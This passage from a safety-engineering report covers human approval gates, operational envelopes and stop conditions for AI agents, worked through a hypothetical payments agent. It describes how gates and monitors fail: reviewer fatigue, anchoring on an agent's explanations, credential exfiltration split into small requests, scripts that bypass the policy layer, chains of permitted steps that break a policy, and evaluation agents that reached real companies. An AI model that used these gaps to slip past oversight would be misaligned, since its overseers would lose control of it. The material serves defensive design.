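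The same review can be a gate for one action and an after-the-fact check for another. If an engineer reads an agent's code before merging it, the review gates the merge, but the agent may already have run dozens of commands without prior review while writing that code.

Reviewers can also change an action instead of only approving or refusing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Bedrock Agents, an Amazon service for building agents, which can return control to a person who then changes the action's parameters. If an agent requests approval for a £400 refund when £40 is due, an engineer could correct the amount and let the refund proceed.

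### The gate as a control loop

In STPA's terms, the engineer is a controller whose control actions are "approve" and "refuse". The request is feedback, and the engineer's process model is their understanding of what the action would change. Whether this loop works depends on what triggers a request, what the engineer sees, what the approval covers, when the approval expires, and what happens if nobody answers.

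A rule in the policy layer triggers the approval gate. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to an agent's tools and derive rules that block some actions, require others, allow others and send the rest to a person for confirmation. They reserve confirmation for ambiguous or high-stakes actions because people get used to frequent prompts. In their example, a calendar agent moves a work meeting and reveals the owner's medical appointment to colleagues in the notification email. A rule can keep private details out of such emails, so the agent needs to ask only when the owner might want to include them. For the payments agent, the policy layer could hold any deletion for approval unless the backup system confirms a usable copy. The rules for actions that pass without approval belong to the operational envelope.

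Approval prompts often show only the next command, which may give the user little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking command to run a setup script. Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, but the prompt does not show that the agent copied raw rows into the file.

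Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which broke the user's stated restriction.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
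| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the facts. The further gain from organising them is uncertain, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. When the violation ran through several intermediate steps, organising the facts made no difference, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version. The payments company should still show the engineer the original task, the exact volume, what currently uses it and whether a backup exists, using data from the storage service, not the agent.

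An approval must also apply only to the action the engineer reviewed. In the working draft *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) argues that a coding tool can execute a different action from the one a person approved, and proposes tying each approval to a specific person, agent, session, tool, set of arguments, scope and expiry time. An approval for a deletion should name the volume by its permanent identifier and permit one deletion. It should expire after perhaps fifteen minutes, or sooner if the task closes or the volume's contents change.

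The last design choice is what the system should do when nobody answers an approval request. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an unattended run that needs a person's answer can wait until someone opens the session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that in runs without a user interface, the program instead stops the agent after repeated blocked actions. Waiting is a good default for deleting records but a bad one for restarting a failed payment service. The payments company therefore needs a separate default for each kind of action and a second engineer whom the system alerts after a few minutes.

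### Unsafe control actions at the gate

A gate can fail through the policy layer, which decides which actions to hold, or through the engineer, who decides which of those to permit. The letters in the table refer to the payments agent's hazards: unchecked high-impact changes (B), activity too fast to stop or reverse (D), and a payment service that cannot complete payments (E).

| Failure | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
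|---|---|---|
| Gate not triggered | The policy layer does not hold a deletion when the volume holds the only copy of transaction records and no approval covers it [B, D] | The policy layer must hold a deletion until the backup system confirms a usable copy or an approval names that deletion |
| Wrong approval | The engineer approves a deletion when no task calls for it and the volume holds the only copy of transaction records [B, D, E] | The engineer must check the task record and the storage service's data before approving |
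| Late approval | The engineer approves a restart after customers have been unable to pay for an hour [E] | Someone with authority must answer an urgent request within five minutes |
| Old approval, changed action | The policy layer passes a deletion on an earlier approval when the volume's contents have changed since [B, D, E] | The policy layer must compare the call and the volume with the approval at the moment of execution |

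The gate may not trigger because each step looks minor. Bahidika gives the example of an agent that reads a file of credentials and sends the contents out in 25 small requests, none of which would need approval by itself. Bahidika proposes running counters that raise the level of oversight as such actions add up, but has not tested them. The refund example, with its 500 payments of £40, needs the same kind of counter.

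Exemptions can also keep a gate from triggering. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most human approvals, lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without a check because version control can usually restore them. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand account of a stress test, reports that many risky changes went through this exemption. A service may act on an edited configuration file before the file is restored.

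An old approval can be dangerous even if the command has not changed. Suppose the engineer approves a command that runs a clean-up script, and the agent then edits the script to fix an error. The command still matches the approval, but it now deletes different volumes. To detect this, the policy layer has to store a fingerprint of the script with the approval and compare it with the current script before execution.

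A late approval can also do harm. If the agent requests a restart at 3 a.m. and the engineer approves it at 9 a.m., the restart interrupts the busiest hour of the day. Approval requests therefore need expiry times.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the payments agent takes 2,000 actions a day and a careful review takes three minutes. Reviewing every action would take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than twelve engineers. Reviewing 2% of the actions, or 40 a day, would take two hours.

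Suppose also that two of the 2,000 actions are harmful. If *H* is the number of harmful actions, *r* the share of them that the gate routes to a reviewer and *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, the number that gets through is

*H* × (1 − *r* × *c*)

If an agent attempts two harmful actions a day, a gate that routes 90% of them to an alert reviewer who catches 80% lets through 2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.56 a day. A gate that routes everything to a tired reviewer who catches 25% lets through 1.5 a day. The selective gate performs better even though a tenth of the harmful actions never reach its reviewer. At the same routing rate, it lets fewer through as long as its reviewer catches more than about 28% of the harmful actions they see.

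All these numbers are assumptions, and the 90% is the most optimistic. To send 90% of harmful actions to review while holding only 2% of all actions, the company must already recognise most harmful actions from their outward features. The model also treats all harmful actions as equally bad. If the 10% of harmful actions that the selective gate misses include the deletion of the transaction records, it may be worse than a gate that misses a hundred wrong refunds.

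The formula also leaves out the downside of refusing legitimate requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about 14% of them even with the best prompt. At that rate, the payments company would have five or six wrong refusals a day. The formula doesn't include the time requests spend in a queue, harm that builds up over several actions, or an agent trying another route after a refusal. The catch rate is also fixed in the formula, but people's attention depends on how many requests they have already seen.

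### How people respond to approval prompts

Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Some users also turn the prompts off. In Anthropic's figures from early 2026, the most experienced users did so about twice as often as newcomers. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt.

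*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the approval prompt gave too little information. Because these are all reports of problems, they do not show how often automatic approval causes problems.

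Anthropic also ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring attention. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after many prompts, but fatigue does not explain why more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, may be part of the reason. The testers were also working in someone else's test environment, where a mistake would not harm them, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing its automated alternative was better. An engineer responsible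 for live payment records would probably do better than 13.6%, though the experiment gives no reason to expect 80%.

The choice of gate matters much less when the formula uses these measured rates. A selective gate whose reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions would let through about 1.7 of the two a day, compared with 1.9 for a gate that sends every action to a reviewer who catches 5%. Sending fewer actions to the reviewer helps substantially only if the reviewer examines them.

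Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found more caution among people without a software background. In a simulated day, an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these overreaching actions. That figure includes a harmless phone call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 approved. About a third approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet, and about a third let the agent read private messages. Some participants may have approved overreach deliberately because they considered the action useful.

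### Anchoring on the agent's rationale

A reviewer who has time and reads everything can still fail to provide an independent check. Carlucci and colleagues found this using the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in connected activities can combine to cause harm. In their model of a coding agent, the developer passes the reviewer both the code and the agent's explanation of it, so the explanation sets the reviewer's expectations before they have judged the code independently.

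Suppose the payments agent writes, "This volume is left over from last month's migration and is no longer in use." The engineer sees that the volume is called "migrate-3", which fits the explanation, and approves the deletion. Without the explanation, the engineer might have asked which services were using the volume.

Carlucci and colleagues could not show how strong the effect is because they had no operational data. Related research makes the effect plausible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own.

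Anthropic's engineers found a similar effect in an automated reviewer. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot talk it into a wrong decision. When the engineers added the explanations and the tools' outputs, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. This shows that more context can make a review worse, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the outputs, and a classifier's results may not apply to human reviewers.

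The company can have the engineer review the task record and the storage service's data and enter a provisional decision before opening the agent's explanation. The engineer should still see the explanation, because it may contain information the engineer lacks. If the engineer then changes the decision, the company has a record of what prompted the change.

### Whether gates become a formality

The case for approval gates is that the person approving has information unavailable to any other control, such as whether the engineer wanted a particular volume deleted. A person can also refuse an action that no rule anticipated, as the software maintainer did in AISI's most serious incident.

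Critics reply that reviewers stop checking what they approve, even though the gate still requires their approval. The Singapore Consensus reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, and it describes work at Google DeepMind on attacks that would exhaust reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Carlucci and colleagues expect review to weaken as agents produce more work for the same number of reviewers. A gate that has become a formality can be worse than none, because managers may give the agent broader permissions in the belief that someone is checking its actions.

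One option is to use fewer, better-chosen gates. Anthropic's data offers some support for this, since users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, users may reject a plan because it is not what they wanted, so the difference does not show that they notice more dangers in plans.

Yan's experiment counts against this reply, because fewer prompts did not bring more scrutiny. A second group of participants wrote standing rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided on every action. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. In a third group, a model passed eight harmless actions and left ten for the participants. They blocked 54% of overreach, compared with 60% for those who saw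 all 18 prompts, so a higher concentration of questionable requests did not make them more careful. But the sessions lasted around eleven minutes, probably too short for much fatigue to develop, so the experiment is weak evidence about an engineer on the fortieth request of a shift. Yan also assigned some later recruits to the rule-writing group without randomisation.

Giving the reviewer independent evidence has better support, mainly from Hossain and colleagues' experiment. It also addresses anchoring, which having fewer gates would not. But the volunteers took about twice as long to decide with full evidence as with a bare prompt.

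A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 80% of the harmful actions they see, together they catch 96%, and the selective gate lets through 0.27 harmful actions a day instead of 0.56. The review work doubles to four hours. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and catches only a fifth of what the first missed, the gate still lets through 0.49 a day, a small improvement for two more hours of work. The second reviewer should decide without seeing the first decision, and the company should reserve this arrangement for actions such as deleting the only copy of records.

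Automated review is the response that companies have developed furthest. Claude Code's automated reviewer first applies a fast filter that tends to block, then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the full process blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of harmful ones, though the 17% represents about nine misses in only 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated an earlier remark or approval by the user as consent to the new action.

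In the later experiment, the automated reviewer stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers had stopped 13.6%. Its accuracy did not fall in longer sessions. Machine Heart reports a miss rate of 81% in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Hossain and colleagues' monitor, which tracks where the contents of each file came from, detected 89% of violations. When part of the activity record was missing, it detected only 64% of those that built up over several steps. A reviewer's error rate therefore depends on the cases it is tested on, so the payments company would have to measure the rate on its own cases.

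If a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate did apply to the payments agent's 2,000 actions, an automated reviewer would let through 0.34 harmful actions a day and wrongly block about eight good ones. The selective human gate would let through 0.56 harmful actions a day, even assuming an alert reviewer. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems, and its engineers describe auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who already checks every action carefully. The payments company can use both, with an automated reviewer for every call and an engineer for the few deletions and refunds whose harm would be permanent. The combination helps most if the engineer reviews those actions as carefully as they would without the automated approval.

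### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. This is a modest requirement, and none of the experiments above tested whether such awareness helps reviewers catch more errors.

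The article does not generally require approval before each action, so a company could meet it with monitoring and a reliable means of stopping the system. Its closest equivalent to an approval gate applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

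These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An agent that clears storage and issues refunds probably falls outside both groups, but the company would have to reconsider this if it let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness.

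## Operational envelopes

An operational envelope is the enforced set of actions and conditions within which an agent may act without further approval. If the approval gate holds 40 of the payments agent's 2,000 daily actions, the envelope determines which 1,960 run without a person's decision. Permission limits determine what an agent's credentials can do at all. The envelope adds conditions, such as which volume an agent may delete, how much it may refund in a day and whether a backup must exist.

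### From aircraft and cars to agents

The term comes from aviation, where an aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely. The wings produce too little lift below a certain speed, and the structure may fail above a higher one. The limits depend on each other, since a heavier aircraft has to fly faster to stay up.

Designers of automated vehicles use a related idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) extends it to autonomous systems in general. Its example is a car that can drive itself only on motorways. If an accident diverts the car onto a minor road, it has left its domain, even if the road is easy, because nobody has shown that it drives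 safely there.

Physics sets most of a flight envelope, whereas an operational design domain also reflects what the designers have tested. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea of an operational envelope to language-model agents and adds institutional rules. In its example, a robot can cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy forbids it at certain hours. Almost all of the payments agent's limits are institutional rules. No physical law prevents a refund of a million pounds, so the company has to choose the limit and build the mechanism that enforces it.

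### Dimensions and the permitted set

An agent's envelope can limit at least seven things.

| Dimension | What it limits | Example for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which commands the agent may use | Restart, delete and refund |
| Targets | What it may use them on | The volumes in the task record |
| Data | Which information may go where | No card details in messages to other customers |
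| Amounts | The size of one action and of a total | £1,000 per refund, £2,000 a day |
| Rate | How often it may act | Two restarts an hour |
| Duration | How long it may continue | Three hours for a clean-up |
| Reversibility | Whether someone can undo the action | A usable backup of the volume |

*Mozi* (2026), which describes AI agents for drug discovery, defines a feasible region within the set of all actions an agent could take. A plain list of actions is too coarse for STPA, though, because the same action can be safe in one context and unsafe in another. The envelope therefore contains pairs. Let *a* be an action with all its details and *c* its context, which includes the task, the state of the systems and what the agent has done recently. With a permitted set *E* and an approval set *G*, the policy layer applies this rule:

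- run *a* if (*a*, *c*) is in *E*
- hold *a* for approval if (*a*, *c*) is in *G*
- block *a* otherwise

Deleting a listed volume that has a backup is in *E*, and deleting one without a backup is in *G*. Deleting an unlisted volume is in neither, so the policy layer blocks it. If the backup system does not respond, the policy layer must treat the volume as having no backup.

The policy layer can also put the agent in a restricted mode, which replaces *E* with a smaller set. This is useful when the problem is a change in the conditions around the agent rather than any single action.

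### The payments agent's envelope

Each rule below traces to an unsafe control action. The letters refer to the hazards from the earlier analysis: unchecked high-impact changes (B), work outside validated conditions (C), activity too fast to stop or reverse (D) and a payment service that cannot complete payments (E).

| Rule | Unsafe control action | Outside the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delete a volume only if the task record lists it and the backup system confirms a usable copy | The agent deletes a volume when no task calls for it and the volume holds the only copy of transaction records [B, D, E] | Block an unlisted volume; hold a listed one without a copy for approval |
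| 2. Stop deleting once the task's space target is met or three hours have passed | The agent continues a clean-up after it has freed enough space and only volumes in use remain [B, D, E] | Block |
| 3. Refund no more than the transaction record shows as due, up to £1,000 per refund and £2,000 a day | The agent refunds £400 when only £40 is due [B]; the agent issues another refund when unreviewed refunds already total thousands of pounds [B, D] | Block an amount above what is due; hold one above a limit for approval |
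| 4. Restart the payment service only after three failed health checks in a row, at most twice an hour | The agent restarts the payment service when customers are paying normally [E] | Hold for approval |
| 5. Write refund notes only from a fixed template and the customer's own transaction | The agent issues a refund when its note contains another customer's card details [D] | Block |
| 6. Change or delete anything only with the model version, tools and volume names that the company has tested | The agent deletes a volume when the company has renamed its volumes since the last test [C] | Restricted mode: read logs, report, and restart the payment service under Rule 4 |

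Rule 3 would stop the 500 wrong refunds of £40 at the 51st, which would take the day's total above £2,000. Rule 4 permits restarts as well as limiting them, so if the payment service fails at night, the agent can restart it without waking the engineer, even in restricted mode.

The trace also helps when someone wants to change a rule. An engineer who finds the backup check in Rule 1 annoying can look up which deletion it prevents before asking the operations manager to drop it.

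None of the rules covers editing records, so the policy layer blocks every edit until the company writes a rule for it.

### From STPA to rules on data and sequences

Doshi and colleagues use a calendar agent to work through the whole path from hazard analysis to enforceable rules. Its three tools list events, update an event and send an email. The agent can move a meeting and send a notification email that reveals the user's medical appointment, even though every tool works and no attacker is involved.

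The analysts first list what each person affected by the agent values, then restate each value as a loss to avoid. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely notice, so another is a late update. The analysts then look for behaviour that could cause each loss, decide which losses matter enough to address, and write requirements. In this example, notification emails must contain only the essential details of the event, with nothing private unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell all other attendees about a change.

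A program cannot check "essential" or "promptly", so Doshi and colleagues turn each requirement into a specification. The first becomes a rule on data flow. An event's details are private from everyone not attending it, anything derived from them is at least as private, and no email may contain data that is private from its recipient. The second becomes a rule on the order of tool calls, which requires one email to every attendee directly after each update.

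They enforce these specifications with four kinds of rule.

| Kind | Effect | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Denies a flow | Private data may not enter an email |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | An email to each attendee must follow an update |
| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking | The first such email to each attendee needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

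Enforcing the rules requires knowing which data is private. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, so that every tool has to supply labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. The system could then block any flow from data labelled private to a tool labelled as writing to the outside, and ask the user when a label is "unsure". A company can probably trust the labels on its own tools, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification.

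To test the logic, they built a model of the system in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. Its analyser tries every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an email when the model had no rules, but found none once the rules were added. The rules still allowed harmless sequences, such as moving an event and notifying people.

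The guarantee applies to the model, with those tools and up to that length. It applies to a real agent only if the labels are correct and every call passes through the check. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept calls. They leave for later evaluation how many risky interactions it would cover, how it would affect useful work and how burdensome the confirmations would be.

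The adaptation also omits parts of STPA. Its published example has no control structure and does not go through the four types of unsafe control action. These omissions matter little in an example with three tools. At the payments company, however, an analyst who worked this way might miss the queue that delivers Monday's delete command on Tuesday, because the agent's sequence of calls would look correct.

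### Checking a plan before the first call

A mustlist rule is harder to enforce than a blocklist rule because the policy layer can stop an email but cannot make the agent write one. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the agent produce a complete plan and checking it before any tool runs.

In one example, an airline's policy allows a cancellation only if the booking is at most 24 hours old and the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. The agent's draft plan looks up the reservation, calculates the booking's age, and cancels or refuses. Dafny, a program that proves properties of code, finds that the plan can reach the cancellation without checking whether the passenger has already flown part of the booking. SOTERIA rejects the plan and returns the error, and the agent tries again, up to eight times. The same check establishes that every call has valid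 inputs and that the plan can't get stuck halfway.

An agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor checks each call against the rules at execution time. The plan includes an alternative for the agent to follow if the monitor blocks a call.

He and colleagues tested SOTERIA with four models on 207 tasks, and no run broke a rule. The best of the four alternative set-ups kept to the rules in 93% of tasks. The next table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four models. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

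| Tasks | Best alternative | SOTERIA |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings (50) | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail orders (114) | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Long tasks with files and documents (43) | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The monitor enforced the same specifications by which He and colleagues judged the runs, so the perfect record on rules is not very surprising. An agent that did nothing would also score highly on this measure. The success rates are more informative, and they show that a strictly limited agent can still do useful work on well-defined customer service tasks. The results on the long tasks are mixed. Without any guardrail, Opus completed 30.2% of them when runs with violations are included, so the restrictions may have kept it from completing some tasks.

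The verified plans and the monitor both contributed. On the airline tasks, verified plans alone kept two smaller models within the rules in only 80% and 58% of cases. Adding the monitor raised both to 100%. SOTERIA cost about two to seven times as much per airline task as an unguarded agent because it plans again at each turn of the conversation.

A language model translated written company policies into specifications, which people then corrected. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced between 24 and 41 formulas. He and colleagues also repaired wrong specifications and added missing ones while auditing their results. A payments company could not wait for an audit to reveal a missing rule, because that rule might be the one on deleting backups. STPA can help here, since a policy document may never mention the hazard.

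Faulty rules are common. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) also translates policies into rules automatically, and its checks repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. Some rules blocked the tool needed to satisfy them. At the payments company, a similar rule would require a backup check before every storage call and so block the backup check, which is itself a storage call. One rule from the development stage refused 95.9% of the calls in successful tasks. The payments company can find such rules with little effort by replaying last month's calls against each new rule before enforcing it.

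### At the edge of the envelope

An envelope works only if something can detect when the agent has left it. Hawkins and colleagues warn that perfect recognition is impossible and that designers often have to measure a substitute. A car, for example, might treat rain as too heavy once its wipers switch to high speed. The list of volumes in Rule 1 is likewise a substitute for what the task requires, and it becomes wrong as soon as the engineer's needs change and the list does not.

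They also recommend safety margins. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might have its limit set at 12 km/h, because its sensors are noisy and slow. Rapid switching across the boundary is also dangerous. If the payment service's health check alternated between pass and fail every few seconds, a rule that followed each reading would alternately permit and forbid a restart. Rule 4 therefore requires three failures in a row.

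Designers need to plan what the system does outside the envelope as carefully as they set the boundary. Handing control to a person may be too slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite findings that a driver can need around 35 seconds to steer steadily after taking over from an automated car. Stopping everything can also be unsafe. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA to Amazon's warehouse robots, starting from a design with only two states, normal operation and emergency stop. One of the nine unsafe control actions it lists is a stop that lasts too long because the robot has misidentified an object.

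Negri proposes a runtime safety supervisor between the human operator and the robot's navigation. One part monitors for unfamiliar inputs, declining accuracy, delays and failing sensors. Another predicts how the risk will change, and a third selects a proportionate response, from a change of mode or a lower speed to an emergency stop. A robot that normally travels at up to 2 metres per second would have to slow to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds of the supervisor detecting one of these problems. The restricted mode in Rule 6 follows the same principle.

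The supervisor is still a proposal. In March 2026 the simulations were under way, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots. Negri's slides list all eight safety requirements as satisfied, but that can only refer to the design.

Carlucci and colleagues base the envelope on what the company has established. Two of their constraints require the company to define and enforce the limits of the agent's validated profile, and to halt the task or continue it in a degraded mode under closer oversight if the agent is working outside those limits. Another requires a company whose model has outgrown its safeguards to strengthen them or shrink the envelope to what they can cover.

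Under the second constraint, a better model may have to start with less freedom than the one it replaces. If the payments company installs a new model while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one, Rule 6 puts the agent in restricted mode until the company has tested the two together. Carlucci and colleagues leave open how to measure whether safeguards match a model's abilities. Rule 6 avoids the question by treating everything untested as outside the envelope. This is safe, but it will sometimes restrict an agent that would have done no harm.

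### Stated and enforced envelopes

A company can state an envelope in the agent's instructions or enforce it with a barrier that works whatever the agent decides. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models given the policy only in the prompt kept to it in 41.9% to 90.4% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task.

Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, in which Claude models reached real organisations, show what can happen when an agent's stated operational envelope differs from its actual one. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner. The prompts included a false statement that there was no internet access, which not only failed to restrain the models but also led some of them to mistake a real company for part of the exercise.

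Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident to the three already disclosed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is some evidence that such incidents are rare, but the first search had missed the fourth one. A company should not need to search transcripts to find out whether a test machine is online. The machine could have tried to reach an outside address before the evaluation began.

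The payments company can put a policy layer around its one agent. A developer that releases a model to the public cannot put one in every customer's systems, so it depends much more on the model's own restraint.

Enforcement can also be incomplete. *guardscope* (2026) lists 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and eight places where designers put their controls, and points out that a control checks only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the payments agent is allowed to run scripts for log analysis. If a script can connect directly to the storage service, its deletions never reach the policy layer. The company can test for this by comparing the policy layer's record with the storage service's log, since any deletion that appears only in the storage log bypassed the policy layer.

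*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that external enforcement can hide an agent's repeated attempts to break a rule. Bouke's audit found that few evaluations separate blocked attempts from successful ones. The policy layer should therefore report repeated blocks to the engineer.

The agent's instructions should also state its limits, so that it can plan within them and make fewer calls that the policy layer rejects. The company should generate this part of the instructions from the rules that the policy layer enforces, so that the two stay consistent.

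### Open-ended tasks and permitted combinations

The main objection to envelopes is that no list of rules can cover everything an agent might do when it chooses its own steps. The agent may do something the rule writers never considered, or combine permitted actions into a forbidden result.

Blocking by default works well for unforeseen actions. An action missing from the list does not run, and the company loses some useful work until it adds a rule. The default gives no protection when the action is on the list but the list omits a relevant condition. Negri describes warehouse robots whose operational domain limits the brightness of the lighting but not its colour. In one scenario, the colour changes over three months and the accuracy of the robots' perception falls from 98.2% to 91.7%, although every robot stays inside its stated domain. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list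 every scenario in a complex, open environment.

Doshi and colleagues reply that companies should build agents for narrow tasks, because a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for precise safety requirements. This works for an agent that clears storage and issues refunds, but they effectively concede the objection for a general assistant with command-line access, the kind of agent many companies want.

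Combinations of actions are harder to limit. Suppose the payments company adds a rule that lets the agent correct wrong amounts in transaction records. The agent can now change the amount due from £40 to £400 and then refund £400. Both actions are within the rules, but the agent has in effect set its own refund limit. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) reports that individually permitted steps broke an overall policy on consent in 22 of 60 runs with a live agent. *ChainCaps* (2026) cites a study that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools across 19 of 20 real applications.

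Designers have answered by extending the rules from single calls to chains:

- *ToolGuardian* (2026) checks sequences. It allows a database query and an update to an outside project page separately, but denies the update when it would carry database records.
- *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives a chain only the permissions that all its tools share. If log data may go to engineers and managers, and a ticket tool may write to engineers and support staff, the combination may write only to engineers.
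- *ChainCaps* attaches restrictions to the data, so that authority can only shrink as the agent passes a value from one tool to the next, even after rewriting it.

At the payments company, a sequence rule could hold any refund that relies on a record the agent has edited. Such rules cause more work to be refused. A long chain of tools can have no permissions that every tool shares, and *ToolGuardian* found that more detailed information about tools sometimes caused powerful but legitimate ones to be rejected.

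Monitors that examine runs one at a time cannot detect one class of violation. Suppose company policy forbids refund decisions that depend on what a customer bought. The agent refuses a refund to a customer who bought medicine and gives a reason that the policy accepts. A fair agent could have produced the same record, so a monitor that flagged it would also flag compliant behaviour. The violation appears only when someone compares this run with one in which the customer bought shoes and everything else was the same. *Local Allow, Global Deny* proves that a monitor that never flags a compliant run will detect none of these violations. The company can test for them before deployment by making such comparisons. It can also withhold purchase details from the agent so that it cannot use them directly.

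Limits on amounts and reversibility help even when nobody has foreseen a harmful combination of actions. An agent that edits records to raise the refunds it issues would still reach a £2,000 daily limit, and a reviewer would see the next request. But a limit works only on harm that the company counts, and the edited records would not appear in any total.

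## Stopping and reversing an agent in time

Suppose the payments company lets its agent correct amounts in transaction records, and the agent starts getting them wrong. These edits don't count toward any daily limit, so someone has to notice the errors, stop the agent and correct the records. Even a correct stop command is unsafe if it comes too late.

Carlucci and colleagues include among their unsafe control actions an oversight team shutting down an agent after it has produced harmful output. This can happen even if nothing breaks. The warning may wait in a queue before it reaches the team, or the team may see the problem at once but have to wait for permission to act.

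### The timing condition

Carlucci and colleagues require detection and intervention to take less time than the agent's "operational velocity". This compares a time with a speed, so nobody can check whether a system meets the requirement. Reading "velocity" as the interval between actions doesn't help much, because harm also depends on whether an action can be undone. An agent that deletes one volume a day leaves a long interval, but its first deletion may be permanent, while an agent that writes a draft every second does no harm if someone can throw the drafts away.

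Their definition of loss of control is a better starting point. It describes people who can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes within the time needed to prevent serious harm. The condition then becomes

detection time + decision time + execution time < time until the harm can no longer be undone

Both sides start at the harmful action. Detection ends when the alert reaches someone who can order a stop, and decision ends when that person gives the order. Execution includes stopping the agent and reversing what it did.

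If detection takes 30 minutes, the same as OpenAI's delay before review, the agent in the earlier example, which acts every ten seconds, takes 180 further actions in that time. If the on-call engineer then needs five minutes to decide and one minute to stop the agent and cancel its last action, the response takes 36 minutes and the agent takes 216 further actions in total. Whether that is fast enough depends on what the agent did.

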